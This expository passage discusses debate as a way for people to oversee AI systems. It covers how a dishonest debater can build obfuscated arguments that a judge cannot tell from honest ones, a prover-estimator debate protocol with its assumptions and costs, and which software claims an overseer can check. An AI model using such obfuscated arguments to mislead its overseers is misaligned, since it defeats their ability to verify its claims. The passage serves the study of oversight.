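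1. It has no factor below some number *X*.
2. It has no factor above *X*.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but she can't tell which without knowing something about where the factors are. Whichever claim she disputes, the dishonest debater can split its range in two and make two more claims. Nearly every small range contains no factor, so the judge will almost always end up looking at a true statement.

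A judge can't simply distrust debaters who say "there is a mistake somewhere, but I don't know where," but a dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is correct.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a good judge, because the honest debater could explain that factors are known to be hard to find. The physics debates worried them more. To build an obfuscated argument, a debater chose a smaller claim that would support the false answer and had about an even chance of being true. After several such steps, the debater either was defending something true or had gathered enough false assumptions to support almost anything. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct such arguments for every physics question they had studied, and they could not tell these apart from honest arguments, which were also long and complicated. They give no figures for how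 often judges accepted the obfuscated arguments, so their conclusion is the judgment of a few experienced people.

They concluded that people can trust a long argument only if checking random steps would find a flaw. The argument must either be short enough to search or have a conclusion that can be false only if many steps are wrong. Random checks of a schedule have the same limit.

### Estimating where the mistake might be

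Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to overcome the problem by no longer requiring the second AI system to find the flaw. They call the first system Alice and the second Bob. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator. The debate works as follows:

1. Alice makes a claim, and Bob estimates the probability that it is true.
2. Alice supports the claim with a few smaller claims.
3. Bob estimates how likely each combination of true and false smaller claims is.
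4. Alice picks one smaller claim and may say that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for that claim, until they reach one that a person can judge.

In each round, Alice gains points if she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses them if she is wrong. Bob loses whatever she gains.

Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten smaller ones, exactly one of which is false, and neither Alice nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each smaller claim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says 90% is too low, she has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 points and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. Bob can also say that the main claim is false, because he says that exactly one of the ten is false. In the older form of debate he would probably have lost, because he had to name the false claim.

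For code, this shifts the burden of proof to the author. Bob may be unable to find a bug, but he can say which parts look risky. Alice then needs to provide tests that make his doubts unreasonable. If her program has a fault that neither of them can find, she can't show that his doubts are misplaced.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this with limited extra computing power, even if Alice is dishonest. For an honest Alice to succeed, two assumptions must hold.

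First, she must know the correct answer to every smaller claim that might come up. Second, her argument must be stable, so that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims have only a small effect on the main one. If each smaller claim has at most an *ε* chance of being different from what she says, the main claim must have at most a *ρε* chance of being different, where *ρ* is a fixed number. Suppose the main claim is that most studies of a drug found that it works, and two-thirds of them did. Then *ρ* is 4, however many studies there are. If the main claim holds only when all of *n* smaller claims hold, *ρ* is *n*, because a single error is enough to make it false.

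Many claims about software are of the second kind. For example, a program is secure only if every part of it is. If Alice knows only an unstable argument for a true claim, she will lose the debate, so the method would reject some good programs. Rejecting a good program is safer than accepting a bad one, but it limits the method's use. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that AI systems might give formal proofs for the parts of an argument where every step matters, and use this kind of debate for the rest.

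The guarantee also differs from Zhang and colleagues' in that it concerns training. A model trained to win these debates should learn to answer nearly all questions correctly, but the guarantee does not limit the chance of a wrong verdict in any particular debate. It also depends on the person's final judgment being correct, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to handle people's systematic mistakes.

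The amount of computation needed is another limit. The bound on Bob's computing work grows more than eightfold with each additional smaller claim per round, so Alice can use only a few. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as *ρ* raised to the number of rounds. With ten rounds, that is about a thousand debates if *ρ* is 2 and a million if it is 4. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an earlier definition of stability that made the main theorem wrong. The next step is to test whether the method works with real language models.

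### Which software can an overseer check this way?

Some claims about software have a check with a known chance of exposing an error, and others have none.

| Claim | Check |
|---|---|
| This list is sorted correctly | Compare the order and the items |
| These shares add up to the bill | Add them |
| This timetable has no conflicts | Go through the list of requirements |
| No timetable could meet these requirements | A computer can check a proof, but the proof may be extremely long |
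| The program fails on less than 5% of ordinary inputs | Run it on 59 random inputs, if someone can recognize a wrong output |
| No input lets an attacker in | No random check is likely to find a single harmful input, so this needs a formal proof |
| The program does what its users want | None, unless someone first states what they want |

The easiest claims to check concern a single output and a short specification. More programs allow such claims than one might expect. Someone who compresses a file can decompress it and compare the result with the original before deleting anything. A compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions, can supply a certificate that a particular translation behaves like the original. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* reports that an expert needed more than a year and a 10,000-line proof to show that one 1,000-line part of a compiler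 was correct for all programs. Certifying each translation as it happens is usually much less work.

An overseer who can't read code could ask an AI system to build such checks into its programs. Someone must first confirm that a check exposes errors at the claimed rate, but only once for each kind of task. After that, a beginner can use the check on programs by any author, however capable or dishonest.

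*Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) shows that, in theory and under certain mathematical assumptions, every computation has a short certificate of its correctness. "Correctness" here means that the computer carried out the program as written. For the faulty bill-splitting program, the certificate would confirm that the program gives $33.33 each when it splits $100 among three people.
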